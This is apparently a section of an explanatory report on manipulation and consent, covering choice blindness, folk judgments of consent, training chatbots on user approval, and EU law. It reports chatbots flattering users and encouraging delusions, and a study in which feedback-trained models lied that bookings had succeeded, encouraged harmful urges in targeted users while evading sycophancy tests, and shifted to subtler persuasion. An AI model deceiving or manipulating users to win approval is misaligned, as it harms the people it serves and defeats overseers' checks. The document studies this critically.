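The 19 users took part because they had been harmed, many came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore can't show how common such harm is or whether flattery caused it. If 95% of all users received this much flattery, about 18 of the 19 would have received it even if flattery were harmless. To find out whether flattery contributed, researchers would need equally long conversations with users who came to no harm.

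The logs show that chatbots encouraged some people's delusions. Most of the messages whose model could be identified came from GPT-4o, now an old model. But *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, found that current chatbots still behave in similar ways.

### Passing and lasting vulnerability

Some people are vulnerable for years, for example because dementia makes contracts hard to follow, and the law gives certain groups special protection. But many of the experiments in earlier sections made ordinary people vulnerable for a few minutes or a night. The students who signed a false accusation were tired only because researchers had kept them awake all night. The surveyor might have ignored the same text a year before his divorce.

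The FBI's figures include victims of every age. People in their forties filed 13,737 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, compared with 16,926 from everyone aged 60 or over. The average reported loss was about $27,000 for people in their twenties and $137,000 for people in their fifties. Older people may lose more because they have more savings, and scammers look for people with money. The figures aren't adjusted for the size of each age group and leave out people who didn't give their age, so they can't show who is most easily deceived.

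Even if a lasting condition greatly increases the risk of being deceived, most victims may not have one. Suppose scammers contact 10,000 people, and 500 of them have a lasting condition that gives them a 4% chance of being deceived. Of the other 9,500, one in ten temporarily faces the same risk because of something like a divorce or bereavement. Everyone else has a 0.2% chance. On average, 75 people will be deceived, and about 55 of them will have no lasting condition. People with a lasting condition are about seven times as likely to be deceived as people without one, so extra protection for them makes sense. But a warning sent only to them would miss nearly three-quarters of the victims.

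## Why manipulated agreement looks genuine

A bank can't identify most fraud victims by who they are, and their answers to its questions may not help either. When the surveyor's bank asked whether he was sure about his £20,000 payment, he said yes, as someone making a sound investment would have. Manipulated agreement looks genuine for four reasons: a yes doesn't show how the person reached it, the person often means it, they will probably defend it afterwards, and onlookers tend to accept it. This is a problem for companies that train chatbots on their users' approval, because manipulation may have produced that approval.

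### What a yes leaves out

A company records the same "accept" click whether the person read the notice, gave up looking for a way to refuse, or clicked out of habit. Similarly, a signed magazine order doesn't show whether the householder wanted the magazine or signed to get the salesman to leave.

A yes is evidence of free and informed agreement only if people say yes more often when they are free and informed than when someone manipulates them. Successful manipulation makes people say yes more often, so a yes can even become a sign of manipulation. In the ebook experiment, 22.4% of people who used the search page chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot. If a shop sent half its customers to each, about 73 of every 100 sponsored books it sold would go to customers who had talked to the chatbot. Roughly 27 of those 73 would have been chosen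 from the search page anyway, but the shop couldn't tell from its sales records which 27.

Companies can learn more by recording how people reach a decision, such as how long they keep the terms open. They can also show a randomly chosen group a plainer screen and see how many still agree. This would show how many decisions the design changed, but not which people it influenced.

### When the target means it

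Trickery changes what a person believes, feels or notices, and he agrees because of that change. The surveyor wasn't lying to his bank, so staff trained to spot a lying customer would have found nothing wrong. If a form had asked whether he understood the risks and was acting freely, he would have sincerely answered yes to both.

A sincere belief can also persist after it has done harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. In some, Claude had endorsed a user's false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and the user appeared to have acted on it by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. Most of these users kept the belief and expressed no regret.

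People who agree under pressure are less often sincere. Most of the students who handed over their phones would have preferred not to, and the householder knew the magazine was overpriced. But people who agree to avoid a scene usually hide their reluctance, since showing it would cause the scene. The sleepless students' signatures look the same whether or not they believed the false accusation.

### Explaining choices afterwards

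*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives a reason to be careful with people's explanations of why they agreed. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

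Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. In interviews afterward, the researchers described the trick to everyone and let those who now suspected swaps look for them in their photographs. Counting every detection, even uncertain ones, participants noticed at most 26% of swaps overall. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

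They had already found it in three smaller computer experiments, where the two pictures swapped places while the participant was moving the cursor.

| Choice between | Participants | Swaps noticed, at the time or later |
|---|---|---|
| Women's faces, on cards | 118 (after excluding 2) | at most 26% |
| Abstract patterns, on a screen | 20 | 19% |
| Women's faces, on a screen | 22 | 32% |
| Men's faces, on a screen | 18 | 37% |

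In the experiment with men's faces, eye-tracking confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

People who missed a swap usually explained the choice they hadn't made as readily as a real one. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. In the paper's illustration, a man who picked a blonde woman says he chose her for her dark hair. Other people were still describing their original choice, such as those who praised a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Many answers were too general to fit one face better than the other. People questioned their own motives in only 5% of the explanations that followed a swap.

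Choosing between strangers' faces matters much less than signing a contract, and the participants had no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues think most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. But people seem to overestimate how much they notice without a warning. Of the participants who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed one.

Later experiments found similar results with sounds, textures, tastes and smells, and with moral and political opinions. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version in Singapore, where participants noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. Explaining a choice also shifted their preferences towards the face they believed they had chosen. The shift was still there minutes later but had gone when the researchers retested them after days or weeks.

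*Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses changes in pupil size and behaviour to argue that people can detect a swap without reporting it. If so, some participants may have been too polite or too unsure to contradict the experimenter, which would fit the phone experiments. Whether or not they noticed the swap, an interviewer would have heard them confidently explain a choice they never made.

A customer who bought phone insurance because of the free month might say in a satisfaction survey that he bought it because he is always dropping his phone. That could be a good reason to have insurance even though it isn't why he bought it.

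### How observers judge deceived agreement

Friends, juries and regulators may also accept manipulated agreement as genuine. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, who also ran the phone experiments, asked people in the United States to judge cases in which someone agreed only because of a lie. Large majorities thought the deceived person had given valid consent. This held in more than two dozen scenarios involving sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts.

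Sommers's respondents largely agreed that coercion and incapacity make consent invalid. But further experiments led Sommers to conclude that people really think a deceived person has waived her rights, and aren't just using the word "consent" loosely.

Sommers found that people's judgments resemble an old legal distinction between lies about what an act is and lies about its circumstances, with the second kind seeming more compatible with consent. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) cautions that testing this explanation requires a way to identify an act's essential features without relying on ideas about consent. If the explanation is right, observers will tend to excuse the lies most useful to a salesman. The customer at the phone counter, for example, knows he is buying insurance and is mistaken only about whether it is worth having.

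Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found something similar for people who decide badly without being deceived. Participants were less likely to accept someone's consent if she lacked the ability to make her own decision, but not if she had the ability and failed to use it. Manipulators usually leave their targets with the ability but not using it. A distracted customer, for example, can still compare prices but doesn't while the shop assistant is talking.

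*The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* argues that judges and juries are likely to underestimate how much pressure people feel when a police officer asks to search them.

Targets of manipulation, like outside observers, may judge their agreement to be genuine. Sommers warns that victims of deception may not complain because they wrongly think they have given up their rights. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) found that contract terms people hadn't read when they signed still worked against them once they discovered the fraud. A company may therefore receive few complaints because it treats its customers well or because they blame only themselves.

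### How approval becomes reward

A company that sells phone insurance has to decide how to interpret a high acceptance rate, but when a company trains a chatbot on users' approval, much of that interpretation is automatic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic method. The model writes several answers to a request. The company scores them with reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One possible signal is whether users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

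If users approve of flattering answers slightly more often than candid ones, flattering answers score higher and become more common. More users then see and approve of them, and the next round of training continues from there. In a very simple model, each round makes every kind of answer more common in proportion to its approval rate, so that

odds of a flattering answer after n rounds = odds at the start × (approval of flattering answers ÷ approval of candid answers)ⁿ.

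Suppose 10% of answers are flattering at the start, and users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 50% of candid ones. After 10 rounds 41% of answers are flattering, and after 20 rounds 81% are. Average approval rises from 51% to 58%, so the product appears to the company to be improving throughout. Real training combines many signals, and a strong signal for accuracy could stop the process.

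### An early test with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on user feedback might do in a bad case. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to discourage the user from travelling. In another scenario, users described harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds, even though the model had already been through safety training.

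Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for that, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't change. Someone reading a sample of conversations could easily miss the problem too. If exactly 2% of conversations are harmful, a person who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of finding none.

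The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario it taught the chatbot to stop lying and instead talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to manipulate people, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose scenarios in which users would reward bad behaviour, and no real person rated anything. The main model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, is also small and old by current standards.

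### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

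The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much the ratings contributed, so the episode doesn't prove they caused the problem.

The events before the release are better evidence of how approval can mislead a company. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy to confirm this. It released the update based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused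 too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other things, when it discovered the problem that weekend, so the feedback was evidently of some use. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour like this even when user trials go well.

### How users rated real conversations

Sharma's study examined ordinary use on a much larger scale, using language models to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really his own, or act against his values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment.

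Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Moderate cases were more common. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

These are rough estimates. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because rating every conversation "mild" would pass it for all but the severe ones.

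To find out what users thought, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation might distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
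| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see these conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. That may be right, but the researchers didn't follow anyone over time. The two columns cover different sets of conversations, and the signs that something had happened often included regret. Someone who comes back to tell the chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up, so defining the group by such signs partly explains its low ratings. The data also leave out people who regretted following the advice but never came back.

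That can't explain the high ratings for distorted beliefs. They suggest that people who have accepted a falsehood remain pleased with the conversation that convinced them, as expected if they sincerely believe it.

How much of this is manipulation is debatable. Anthropic says that users weren't passively manipulated, because they asked for verdicts and ready-made messages and Claude provided them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing its product this way, but the study did find that users were usually asking. On Klenk's view, a chatbot could still be manipulating someone who asked "am I wrong?" if it produced its answer without regard for whether he had good reason to believe it.

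High ratings also don't necessarily make the behaviour more common. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such a model predicts what people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. For each of 360 invented requests designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgment, the researchers generated 32 answers and used the model to choose between them. Choosing this way made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, whereas choosing by raw ratings might have made them more common.

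### Is satisfaction the best evidence of what people want?

A company could reply that users know best what they want, and that ignoring their ratings means imposing someone else's taste. This argument has considerable merit. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Experts who claim to know better may be mistaken or have interests of their own. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. A man who asks a chatbot to write an awkward message to his brother may simply want it written.

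Satisfaction is good evidence about things people can judge immediately, such as whether a joke is funny. It is much weaker evidence when the result comes later or when the influence has changed the belief behind the rating. The simulated customer who approved of a false booking wanted a flight, and his approval showed only that he thought he had one. Discounting his rating wouldn't override his wishes, because he would withdraw it himself once he learned at the airport that he had no flight.

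In cases like his, a company can still rely on users' own judgment if it asks for it once they know more. That won't work for someone who never finds out, such as a user who remains convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, so someone else has to compare his belief with the facts. Such a check is easier to justify for factual beliefs than for values, because an outsider's opinion of what the user ought to care about may be no better than the chatbot's.

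### Signals that carry more information

Asking people later gives excitement and pressure time to fade. In the Singapore experiment, the preferences people had picked up by explaining a choice disappeared within days or weeks. The best time to ask depends on when the result becomes clear. A traveller can judge a booking after the trip, while a customer may not be able to judge an insurance policy until he makes a claim. After a delay, though, many people won't answer, and those who do may have forgotten what they wanted at the time.

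The presence of regret is more informative than its absence, since people who are still deceived have nothing to regret. But regret isn't always a sign of manipulation. Someone may regret buying insurance only because his phone never broke. Users in Sharma's study who had sent messages drafted by Claude said things like "it wasn't me", which is a complaint about how they came to act, not just about the result. Even that isn't conclusive, because people can disown choices they really made. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement.

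A more direct check is to explain how the influence worked and ask whether the person still agrees. As an invented example, suppose that half of all agreements are manipulated, and that after a full explanation, 90% of people who agreed freely would confirm their decision, compared with 30% of those who were manipulated. The chance that an agreement was free is then 75% if the person confirms it and 12.5% if they withdraw it.

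Two of the experiments ended with something like this check. In the ebook study, the share of people who kept their book fell only slightly once they learned how the chatbot had promoted it, but they had little reason to reconsider because the alternative was only $1. Johansson and colleagues explained the card trick afterwards to their participants, who all then gave informed consent. But the experiment was already over, and refusing would have meant objecting to the researcher in person.

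Explaining how a manipulation works helps most when the target is being tricked. The householder already knew that the salesman was making him feel guilty, so he would learn nothing from an explanation and would do better to decide after the salesman had gone. The target also has to believe the person giving the explanation. The surveyor might have dismissed his bank's account of the fraud because he trusted the woman more than the bank.

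Companies could train chatbots on these better signals, and Sharma and colleagues recommend research into using long-term outcomes. But rewarding a system for approval a month later would also reward it for creating false beliefs that last that long. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long-term results improve. A company could guard against this by collecting some delayed and informed judgments that it never uses for training. If users' immediate ratings rose while those judgments got worse, the company would have good reason to suspect that the chatbot was learning to win undeserved approval.

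## When manipulation makes consent invalid

A company that finds it has manipulated its customers still has to decide whether their consent was valid. Valid consent is agreement that counts as permission, so that an operation is treatment rather than assault, and taking someone's money is a sale rather than theft. The surveyor meant it when he told his bank to send £20,000, but few people would say the fraudsters had his permission to keep the money. The householder who signed a magazine order to get a salesman out of his house is a harder case.

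Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp set out an influential account in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), written with Nancy King. On this account, a patient gives informed consent when she autonomously authorises a treatment, which requires her to act intentionally, understand what she is authorising, and be free from controlling influences. An action is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, so Faden and Beauchamp require only a substantial amount of each.

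That leaves open how much influence is too much, since something influences nearly every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if manipulation is all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then nobody may influence anyone except by argument. A similar rule for consent would invalidate a house sale because the seller had baked bread before the viewing. At the other extreme, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver call an influence coercive when the incentives are so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist. Hardly any manipulation involves incentives that strong, so a rule that invalidated consent only at that point would leave nearly all manipulated consent valid.

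Three invented cases help to test the answers in between.

- **The cookie banner.** A woman looking for a recipe late at night meets a banner with a large "accept" button. Refusing would take two more screens. She is tired, and accepts without reading.
- **The subscription.** A widower pays £10 a month for a companion chatbot and decides to cancel. The chatbot replies that it will be lost without him, so he carries on paying.
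- **The operation.** A surgeon wants his patient to have an operation. He tells her that 90 of every 100 patients survive it and doesn't mention the 10 who die. She agrees.

### Would the truth have changed the decision?

In a 2013 paper about sex and deception, the philosopher Tom Dougherty argued that a person who agrees to sex because of a lie about a deal-breaker has not validly consented. He reasoned that people decide for themselves what they allow, and the deceived person meant to allow something different from what happened. On his view, it doesn't matter whether anyone else would have cared about the lie.

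The same test seems to apply to other kinds of consent, where it can look too strict. Suppose a man selling a sofa pretends to support the buyer's football team but actually supports a rival, and the buyer would never knowingly have bought from a rival fan. The sale is invalid by this test. A defender of the test could accept this result and add that the wrong is small because only a sofa was at stake.

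The test is too lenient in other ways. Under it, the tired woman's consent is valid if the cookie banner is accurate, however awkward it was to refuse. The patient's consent is also valid, because she can work out for herself that 10 in 100 die. It would not be valid if the surgeon had also kept quiet about a common complication and she had assumed there was none. The widower's agreement is invalid only if he believed the chatbot would really suffer and would otherwise have cancelled. If he knew it was only software and felt guilty anyway, his agreement is valid because nobody deceived him.

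### Did the target respond badly to reasons?

Other philosophers focus on how the influence works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits people's ability to act on reasons to make them fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

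All three proposals are about what manipulation is. They provide a test of consent only if we assume that manipulation of this kind always invalidates agreement. Applied to Gorin's version, that assumption has the odd result that a person could reason faultlessly, agree, and still not have given valid consent.

The two ways of giving the odds contain the same information, so a patient whose answer depends on the wording isn't responding only to reasons. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate, and that 65 of those 80 would also have agreed on hearing the death rate. The wording changed the answer of the other 15. Under a test that requires a changed decision, only those 15 have a complaint. On Renzo's view, some of the 65 may have one as well, if they agreed this time because "90" sounded reassuring, even though they would have agreed anyway.

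The encyclopedia's main objection is that philosophers mean several things by "reasons", and the approach is hard to assess until its defenders choose one. As she saw it, the tired woman had a good reason to accept the cookie banner, which was to get to the recipe and go to bed. Someone who knew what the tracking company would do with her data might say she had a better reason to refuse. Her consent is valid if only the reasons she was aware of count, but doubtful if reasons she didn't know about count too.

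If software can't feel abandoned, the widower's guilt was a poor reason to keep paying. But he may also have had a good reason, since £10 a month is cheap for company he enjoys. On Renzo's view, he could still be a victim of manipulation, because he did a sensible thing for the wrong reason. Even so, it would be strange to conclude that he never agreed to pay for something he is glad to have.

### Would the target reject the influence?

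John Christman's theory of autonomy suggests leaving more of this judgment to the person concerned. Roughly, he thinks a desire is someone's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Applied to consent, this would make a person's agreement invalid if she would reject the influence once she learned about it.

An advantage of this test is that it can treat the same pressure differently depending on the person's situation. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an app that uses peer pressure and emotional appeals to help someone quit smoking. The user knows what the app is doing and shares its aim, so he presumably wouldn't reject its influence. A chatbot could use the same appeals to keep a man paying for a subscription he had decided to cancel, and he might well object.

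But the test conflates whether the patient would object to the method with whether she would have decided differently. She might be furious with her surgeon for hiding the death rate and still want the operation. If objecting to the method is enough to invalidate consent, hers was invalid even though she would have agreed anyway. If only a change of decision counts, the surgeon can hide the death rate without invalidating her consent, as long as he correctly guesses that she would still agree.

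The test also depends on a judgment that the manipulator may have affected. The widower could say that he doesn't mind the guilt trip because he can't bear to think badly of the chatbot, much as the surveyor trusted the woman over his bank. Christman sensibly requires the reflection itself to be free from distortion, but deciding what counts as distortion raises the same question the test was meant to answer.

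### Can consent survive a wrong?

All three tests assume that sufficiently bad influence invalidates consent. One could instead hold that the manipulator wronged the target but the target still consented. Most people in Sommers's surveys took roughly this view of agreement obtained by deception.

This view is most appealing in the case of the operation. If the patient's consent was invalid, the surgeon cut her open without permission, and so did an assistant who knew nothing about the conversation. That is a very serious charge against a surgeon who told her one true figure instead of another. It seems more accurate to say that he should have given her both figures, owes her an apology and should perhaps answer to a disciplinary board.

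This view is weak because it lets manipulators keep what they were after. The chatbot company keeps its subscriber and the website keeps its permission to track, so a fine could become just another business cost. The view also can't be right about every case, because it would mean the fraudsters had the surveyor's permission. Its supporters still need another test to identify which manipulation invalidates consent.

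| | Cookie banner | Subscription | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception about a deal-breaker | Valid if the banner is accurate | Invalid only if he believed the chatbot would suffer and this decided it | Valid |
| Poor response to reasons | Depends on whether saving effort is a good enough reason | Doubtful, even if he is glad he stayed | Invalid for those whom the wording swayed |
| Rejection on learning of the influence | Probably invalid, since few people like hidden refusals | Depends on what he says | Depends on what she says, and about which question |
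| Wronged, but consent stands | Valid | Valid | Valid |

Deception about a deal-breaker seems a good enough reason to treat consent as invalid when the stakes are high, as in the surveyor's case. For pressure and framing, the other tests are too often inconclusive to decide by themselves whether someone has committed an assault or a theft. They are better suited to the more modest question of whether the target should be able to get out of the agreement.

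### Is a strict test paternalistic?

A strict test for valid consent protects people from bad agreements by voiding some of the agreements they make, including sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agreements are invalid, and the test catches 40 of them but also rejects one in ten of the other 950. It would void 135 agreements, 95 of which were sound.

A rule that let loneliness or tiredness undo a contract could do the most harm to the people it is meant to protect. Businesses would have a reason to avoid lonely or tired customers, or to demand proof that they were neither. A widower, for example, would find it harder to buy things because other people had decided that widowers can't be trusted to consent.

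Much of this worry goes away if the agreement is voidable rather than void. A void agreement has no effect, whatever the parties want. A voidable one stands unless the wronged person chooses to end it, so the widower could decide whether to cancel and get his money back or keep the chatbot. Voidability doesn't help a person who never finds out about the manipulation, and it works badly when what happened can't be reversed, as with an operation.

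A lenient test also favors one party. If the tired woman's click counts as consent no matter how hard it was to refuse, the website's owner gets the outcome they prefer and she doesn't. The law can address this without judging her state of mind, for instance by requiring a refuse button that is as easy to find as the accept button. She can still agree to tracking if she wants it.

### Undue influence in contract law

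In English and American law, a contract made under undue influence is voidable, which means it stands unless the person who was influenced asks a court to set it aside. English courts can presume undue influence if she placed trust and confidence in the other party and the deal was so unfavourable or unusual that it calls for an explanation. The other party then has to show that she decided freely, for example because she had independent advice.

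A California appeal court considered an unusually complete example in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). A teacher had resigned the day after police arrested him, after 40 hours without sleep. According to his complaint, the superintendent and his school's principal came to his flat and urged him to resign at once. They said he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he refused. The court held that he could pursue a claim of undue influence, although he had not described duress or fraud.

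It also listed signs of excessive persuasion, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish the business immediately, dire warnings about delay, several persuaders against one person, and the lack of an outside adviser. One sign alone proves little, but a court can consider their combined effect, and several together may be enough. The list is almost a summary of how pressure works on attention, emotion, fatigue and status.

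The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody has to bring a case, and the outcome will depend on the details of one relationship. No one will sue over a cookie banner. The widower might argue that he trusted his chatbot as he would a close friend, but a court would have to accept that a subscription service can hold a position of trust, and £10 a month hardly calls for an explanation. Doctors often hold such a position, but undue influence mostly concerns gifts and contracts that benefit the stronger party, so the separate rules on what a doctor must disclose fit the patient's case better.

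### Consent to the use of personal data

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent is not freely given if the person has no genuine choice or can't refuse without suffering for it. A large imbalance of power, such as that between a citizen and a public authority, makes it less likely that consent was freely given. Consent must be specific, so a company can't use one yes for several unrelated purposes. It must also be informed, which means the company has to explain who will use the data and why. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent because they are not unambiguous.

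The company must also be able to show that it obtained consent, and it must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. On paper, the law therefore puts the burden on the party that designed the request, whereas the teacher in California had to go to court to make his case.

The website the tired woman used would probably fail this standard because it made refusing much harder than accepting. If it had offered two equal buttons and a short, clear explanation, and she had pressed "accept" from habit, the company would have a good case that her consent was valid, even though she understood no more than before. The standard mostly concerns how consent is requested, so it doesn't account for inattention and tiredness that the design did not cause. This may be unavoidable, since the company couldn't identify exhausted users without collecting even more data about them.

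The GDPR definition of consent does not cover the widower's payments for a different reason. It applies only to consent for the use of personal data, and he keeps paying under a contract. The definition could protect the intimate things he has told the chatbot, if the company relies on his consent to use them, but not his £10 a month.

Lawmakers have started to use the same words elsewhere. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes a ban on AI systems that create realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. (In the ban, "manipulates" refers to altering images.) Explicit agreement will be easy to check, but someone who agreed because a partner had nagged her for weeks would have to rely on the words "freely given".

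### The manipulation bans in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some uses of AI outright. Point (a) of Article 5(1) covers subliminal techniques that work outside a person's awareness, and techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A technique falls under the ban only if all of the following hold:

1. It aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
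2. It causes people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Point (b) covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it requires no special technique. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

Both points are broader than the European Commission's original 2021 draft, which banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups vulnerable through age or physical or mental disability, and only where the harm was physical or psychological. Cohen criticised the draft, arguing that hiding the content of a message is not the main danger. A tobacco company that pays influencers to smoke in their videos hides only its intention to influence teenagers. She also argued that treating certain groups as vulnerable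 and everyone else as rational overlooks how machine learning can be used to find a particular person's weak points.

The final text addresses the first criticism fairly well, because it covers deceptive techniques even if they aren't subliminal, but it addresses the second only partly. Point (b) now refers to individual people as well as groups, but still recognises only the three listed grounds of vulnerability. The Act's recitals give extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a social or economic situation. A recent bereavement might also count as one, but a sleepless night almost certainly wouldn't.

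The widower could rely on point (a) without belonging to any listed group. He would have to show significant harm, which may be difficult because a year of unwanted payments costs him £120. A million subscribers who each stayed for an unwanted year would lose £120 million in total, and point (a) mentions harm to groups. According to the recitals, harm can also accumulate over time. An enforcement decision would help clarify whether many small losses add up to a significant one. A decision on the word "purposefully" would also help, because a chatbot may have learned its guilt trips from users' ratings without anyone at the company wanting them.

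The Act could protect the tired woman only if an AI system runs the banner, and even then her harm is slight. It doesn't apply to a surgeon who chooses his own words. Because it prohibits practices instead of defining consent, a breach would expose the company to a fine but wouldn't by itself cancel the widower's contract. In that respect, the Act resembles the view that a person can be wronged and still have consented.

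The two manipulation bans have applied since February 2025, when the Commission also published non-binding guidelines on them. Its more recent guidance covers other subjects. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists documents from 2026 on high-risk systems, general-purpose AI and transparency. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July 2026 added two bans to Article 5, on non-consensual intimate material and on child sexual abuse material, and postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

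Depending on the system, the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the prohibitions. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that people can report suspected breaches through a complaint tool. The maximum fine under Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small companies). Since August 2026 chatbots have also had to disclose that they aren't human, but this does little for the widower because he has always known he was talking to a chatbot.

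### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act*, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, the regulation would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones on dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions.

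Article 10 would forbid traders from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm or an AI system. The banned practices would include fake shortages, pre-ticked boxes and messages that shame people for declining, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would also make digital contracts easier to cancel.

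For the widower, two definitions matter as much as the bans. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, so the law would cover a message that stops someone leaving as well as one that gets him to join. They also welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The new test, quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to disability, age and credulity. His wife's death would plausibly qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not, and being tired at midnight is unlikely to count as grave enough.

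The table compares how far each rule reaches. The last column describes a proposal that may change.

| | Undue influence | Data-protection consent | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rushed decisions, no chance to take advice | Hidden or bundled choices, but not unread clicks | Manipulative techniques, if significant harm is likely | Fake shortages, pre-ticked boxes |
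| Emotion | Fear and dependence, mostly within a relationship | Only if refusing has a real cost | As above | Shaming, grave misfortune |
| Fatigue | Exhaustion, together with other signs | Hard refusals, but not tiredness | Not a listed ground | Hard cancellation, but probably not tiredness |
| Status | Trust and dominance | Clear imbalances of power | Some social and economic situations, but not rank as such | Aggressive practices |
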